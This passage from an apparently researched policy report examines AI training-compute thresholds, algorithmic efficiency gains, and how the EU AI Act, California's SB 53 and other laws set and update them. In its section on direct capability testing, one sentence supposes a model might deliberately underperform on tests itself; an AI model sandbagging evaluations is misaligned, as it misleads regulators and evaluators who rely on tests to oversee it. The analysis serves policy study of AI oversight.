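By contrast, the number of new models each year within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays at about 14 to 16 in the median forecast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high scenario) and over 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they rely on the same database. Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, years they had already used to fit it.

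Actual counts are a better check. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, close to halfway between Kumar and Manning's figures of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. Of these, only Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26) had estimates above 10^26. Grok 4 followed at about 5 × 10^26. Three models is fewer than the seven forecast by the end of 2025, but several leading models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens more models were expected to pass 10^25 within months, which fits the forecast for 2026.

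The counts are uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and six of the models are within about 20% of the threshold. It could not rule out that another 22 models also exceed the threshold. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Better algorithms make this method less reliable because a newer model can reach the same score with less compute. Epoch AI did not use this method for Gemini 2.0 Pro for that reason.

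The number of companies affected grows more slowly than the number of models. The 33 models came from twelve developers. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. They warned that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP might soon stop singling out the most advanced models. The European Commission is reviewing the threshold.

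Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to raise such thresholds or cope with many more models. That follows if the aim is to regulate only the leading models. But if 10^25 FLOP marked a dangerous level of capability in 2023, the additional models also warrant regulation, because their developers use at least as much compute, generally with better algorithms. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt many of them.

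Lowering the threshold also has a drawback, which is that it would cover many models without the capability in question. If r is 3, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in early 2023 should fall to 10^23 in 2027. In its May 2025 forecast, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably already above 10^23, about ten times as many as it had found above 10^25. The lower threshold is based on what the most efficient developers can do with that much compute, and many of these models used older or less efficient methods.

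### Can regulators use the measured rate?

The formula requires the rate for a particular dangerous capability, but most published rates describe text prediction or general benchmarks. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, such as loss on a test set, from capabilities, the real-world problems a model can solve. Capabilities can appear abruptly even while performance improves steadily. So even with an exact halving time for loss, a regulator could not predict when a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a model that can, say, carry out a serious cyberattack.

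Some dangerous capabilities may never need much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues note that similar biological design tools could help someone develop a bioweapon. A general threshold of 10^25 FLOP would miss these tools from the start, and lowering it 27-fold would not change that.

Improvements made after pre-training can also cause sudden jumps. If r is 3, the 5- to 20-fold gains that Heim and Koessler cite equal one and a half to almost three years of algorithmic progress. A developer can apply such improvements to a model that was below the threshold when its training ended.

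It is also doubtful that a rate measured while training runs were growing applies to runs that stay small. A fixed threshold fails when someone reproduces an old capability with less compute, so the relevant rate is the one at smaller scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which draws on the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, puts the efficiency improvement between 2017 and 2025 at about 21,400-fold if compute is allowed to grow as it did, but only 155-fold if it is held at 10^18 FLOP. At these rates, the compute needed for a given capability halves about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Over three years, it would fall 42-fold at the faster rate and 6.6-fold at the slower one.

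Even the slower rate depends almost entirely on the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which cannot happen again. But 10^18 FLOP is ten million times below the example's threshold, and many gains that depend on scale could remain if training compute fell from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP.

A comparison in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) suggests that large compute savings are possible close to the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 performed at least as well as Llama 3.1-405B after 2.8 million chip-hours of training, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for the Llama model. Epoch AI estimates that the Llama model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If compute fell in proportion to chip-hours, DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.5 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. It came out in December 2024, only five months after the Llama model. The comparison shows how a model below a threshold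 can match one well above it, but a single pair cannot establish an annual rate of progress, particularly since many people regard the Llama model as inefficient and some doubt DeepSeek's figures.

Distillation also makes the measured fall in compute depend on whether the teacher model's compute is counted. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^23 FLOP on the outputs of a teacher that took 10^25 FLOP, and the new model matches the teacher. The compute needed has fallen 100-fold if only the new training run counts, but not at all if the teacher's compute counts too. Scher's fast catch-up rates generally leave out the teacher's compute.

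### Would a cap on compute slow algorithmic progress?

A threshold that triggers reporting or safety duties doesn't limit how much compute developers can use, whereas a cap would. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a cap might slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this idea on 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight processors. Nine of the innovations needed negligible FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though some required many chips for testing.

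According to Barnett, about half of these innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips. Both limits are far stricter than a cap of 10^25 FLOP on a single training run, which would have blocked none of the experiments Barnett describes.

The estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the innovations may have taken much more compute than the papers report. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly, and might look for innovations that take less of it to test. Excluding experiments that needed almost no compute, the amount used has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median experiment will use 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might then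 slow progress.

Barnett counts each innovation equally, but the transformer and Chinchilla's recipe account for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, so half of the innovations does not mean half of the progress. Under a strict cap, developers could still have discovered the transformer, but they could not have trained models large enough to get its full benefit.

Forethought therefore argues that a hard cap on the size of training runs would work better than people have assumed. Suppose a capability currently needs 10^25 FLOP and no one may use more than 10^24. If r is 3, developers reach the capability within the cap after 2.1 years. If the compute needed halves every 13 months, it takes them about 3.6 years. The 13-month figure comes from much smaller training runs, so the extra year and a half is only illustrative.

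The same reasoning counts against plans to keep increasing compute while restricting algorithmic research. Larger experiments make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice, and even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. But Forethought's argument rests mainly on pre-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning for reasoning probably depends on scale too, but acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive. If these post-training methods work well on small models, a cap would lose its effect faster than the pre-training experiments suggest.

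## How do laws update compute thresholds, and what else has been proposed?

The EU and California both set a fixed amount of training compute in law and require a public body to review it. The EU's reviewer can change that amount directly, while California's can only recommend a change to the legislature.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Under Article 51, a model is in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

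The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, the quality of its training data, its capabilities and its number of users. The Commission could use this power to designate an efficient model that matches the leading models with less than 10^25 FLOP, provided it learns about the model.

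Article 52 gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model has high-impact capabilities, or once they know that it will. This duty clearly applies above 10^25 FLOP, but below that developers have to judge for themselves whether a model matches the most advanced ones. A developer can argue with the notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. If the Commission designated a model as posing systemic risk, the developer can request a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

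Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without reopening the whole law.

The Act doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler think "the most advanced models" means the most advanced at any given time, so the threshold should move with the frontier. But algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler also find the Act's reference to hardware confusing, because better chips affect only the cost of a training run.

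The Commission has been slow to use this power. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. According to LexisNexis's *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July still has the 10^25 figure.

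The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published outside advice on the threshold, which does not represent the Commission's position. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They think it should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 covers too many older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, preferring other regulatory tools if less capable models become dangerous.

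Their case for 10^26 FLOP rests mainly on how many models a regulator can evaluate. They acknowledge that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk is poorly understood, so the recommendation is weak evidence that models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are safe. They also assume that training compute is growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, which is false if Ho's revised guess of 10-fold annual progress is right.

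### California, New York and federal proposals

California's SB 53 (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish basic information about these models and report critical safety incidents. Heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

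Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions to keep them applying to models and developers "at the frontier". It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the state's list of agency reports.

Earlier proposals would have allowed faster changes. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let the Attorney General adjust its definition of a developer by regulation. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model every year. Under SB 53, the legislature has to pass a new law to change the threshold, even if the department finds it badly out of date.

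SB 53 also has no equivalent of the EU's power to designate models below the threshold. The legislature noted in the law's findings that models that are behind the frontier or come from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which may require further legislation.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. That version also covered models distilled from a covered model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, also with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

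The figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied the same figure to exports of model parameters, but the Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

### Ways to update a threshold

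Indexing changes a threshold by a formula fixed in advance. If the formula is meant to track a given capability, any error in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress compounds, as in the earlier example, where the threshold was 37 times too high after three years.

An index that follows the largest training runs requires a forecast of compute growth rather than this rate. Suppose a law raises its threshold 4.5-fold a year, but compute growth slows to 2.5-fold. After three years, the threshold would be 5.8 times too high relative to the largest runs. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators instead publish a non-binding forecast of the threshold to help developers plan.

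If regulators reviewed the threshold every six months, it would be only about 1.8 times too high before each correction in the 37-fold example. Regulators would still need evidence about progress, and Erben and colleagues note that experiments on the largest models are prohibitively expensive. They ask whether regulators could fund their own targeted experiments. Developers can also time their training runs and announcements around fixed review dates.

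For this reason Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, although their summary recommends reviews twice a year. A permanent body could react quickly to a breakthrough, but the rules might then change during a developer's training run, which typically lasts two to six months. Neither arrangement helps if the regulator doesn't act on what it finds, and the EU's experience so far suggests that this is a risk.

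A third approach ties the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. With Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. This rule needs no estimate of algorithmic progress, but it exempts increasingly capable models. Suppose the largest runs grow 5-fold a year and r is 3. A developer that stays just below the threshold can match today's leading model in about 10 months. If r is 10, it takes about 7 months, and without algorithmic progress it takes about 17.

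A single very large, inefficient training run would also raise the threshold for everyone. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

Another option is to set the threshold in effective compute, which counts efficiency gains as if they were extra FLOP. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 effective FLOP, measured against the algorithms of a year ago, and a developer trains a model with 10^25 physical FLOP. If r is 3, the model has 3 × 10^25 effective FLOP and falls below the threshold. If r is 10, it reaches the threshold. If regulators apply one rate to the whole industry, this method is equivalent to indexing, and the same errors compound.

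Regulators could avoid this by measuring each model's efficiency separately, but Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now. Experts disagree about which measure of performance to use and when to apply it. Loss is easy to measure but reveals little about dangerous capabilities, while benchmark scores can jump suddenly and developers can manipulate them. Regulators would also need proprietary information. Another difficulty is that the efficiency gain depends on the scale of training and the older algorithm chosen for comparison, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show.

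Heim and Koessler consider effective compute more suitable for companies' own safety policies. Anthropic's first such policy, from 2023, required new safety tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. Under such a policy, underestimating algorithmic progress delays a test but does not exempt the model from it.

Regulators could also test capabilities directly, which requires no assumption about algorithmic progress. But they cannot test a model before it exists, and it is hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, since a different prompt might reveal it. Developers might also deliberately make a model underperform on tests, or the model might do so itself. Faster algorithmic progress also increases the number of developers whose models might need testing, so regulators still need an easy way to decide which models to examine.

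Rules based on a developer's size are easy to apply, but because of the access effect, they may eventually miss small companies with dangerous models. A threshold based on training cost has a similar weakness. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million and that the price of compute falls about 1.35-fold a year. If r is 3, a cost threshold meant to track a fixed capability would have to fall about fourfold a year, and regulators would need to estimate both r and the fall in compute prices correctly, rather than r alone.

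Some proposals would lower the threshold over time. A draft international agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and let a technical body lower the limit as algorithms improve. Because the agreement would ban runs above the limit rather than attach safety duties to them, the body would ban harmless models if it overestimated progress. If it underestimated progress, someone could train a model with a prohibited capability while staying within the limit.

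Regulators could apply a lowered threshold only to models developed after a certain date, so that it doesn't cover many old, inefficient models. Erben and colleagues worry that this would complicate the rules, though the added complexity seems modest compared with evaluating hundreds of obsolete models.

### Should compute be only a first filter?

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine, and then use evaluations and risk assessments to decide which safety measures to require. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and outsiders such as cloud providers can help verify it without learning how the model works. Training compute also roughly tracks cost, so a compute threshold spares small developers. Capability tests and risk estimates are more closely related to harm, but they take much more work and come later.

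Other laws also use simple filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. Heim and Koessler would let some precautions, such as protecting a model against theft, apply as soon as a developer crosses the compute threshold, as long as the developer can drop them if the model proves safe. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, also treats the threshold as a filter and adds that there needs to be a way to update it.

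This is a good argument for tolerating a threshold that is somewhat too low, because later evaluations can clear harmless models. It is a weaker argument for tolerating one that is too high, because models below the threshold may never be evaluated, and algorithmic progress allows increasingly capable models to stay below it.

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. As Erben and colleagues summarise it, Hooker argues that compute is an increasingly poor guide to capability, since small models often outperform larger ones, and that thresholds don't account for data quality or better training methods. Hooker also objects that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification, that the rules don't specify how to count operations in some modern designs, and that fixed thresholds soon become obsolete.

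Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks how regulators use thresholds, which is mostly to trigger reporting and further scrutiny. Erben and colleagues answer each objection. They propose standard methods for counting compute, and justify the threshold as a way to select the most compute-intensive models. They rely on the Commission's power of designation to cover small but dangerous models.

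Their reply is convincing on measurement. The two main ways of estimating compute, from hardware use and from the model's size and data, usually agree within a factor of two, which is small compared with the tenfold gap between the EU and California thresholds. But they largely concede the criticism about risk, since the designation power is useful because compute misses some dangerous models. Wanting to select the largest training runs is a reason to set some threshold, but it doesn't show that models above it are dangerous or that those below it are safe. Regular updates would address the complaint about fixed figures, but the EU has not yet made one.

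### Compute used after pre-training

Another objection is that much of a model's capability now comes from post-training and from the compute it uses to answer questions. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. That reason no longer holds for some reasoning models, such as Grok 4. SB 53 counts post-training compute, and the AI Act's recitals include compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

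It is still difficult to decide which compute should count toward a threshold. Erben and colleagues would include all computation that directly updates the model's parameters but, despite the wording of the recitals, leave out compute used to generate synthetic data that developers can reuse. For distillation, they would count the compute a finished teacher model uses to help train the new one, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A developer could therefore use a model far above the threshold to train a capable one far below it.

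Erben and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds would stop working if developers kept improving existing models through post-training that uses little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, citing the continued growth of training compute. But developers could still find large training runs worthwhile even if post-training also produced large gains. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future gains from post-training. They doubt that post-training can make up for several generations of growth in pre-training compute, partly because some techniques work better on larger models.

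Compute used to answer questions is harder to include. A model can produce a long chain of reasoning, or generate many answers and select the best, so its performance depends partly on how much compute each user chooses to use. Erben and colleagues consider this compute outside the scope of a threshold for developers, because much of it is used after release. They would count it only when developers use the same techniques during training. A training threshold can therefore miss a model that becomes dangerous only when it uses a lot of compute on each task, and a capability test can miss it too unless the testers allow a similar amount.
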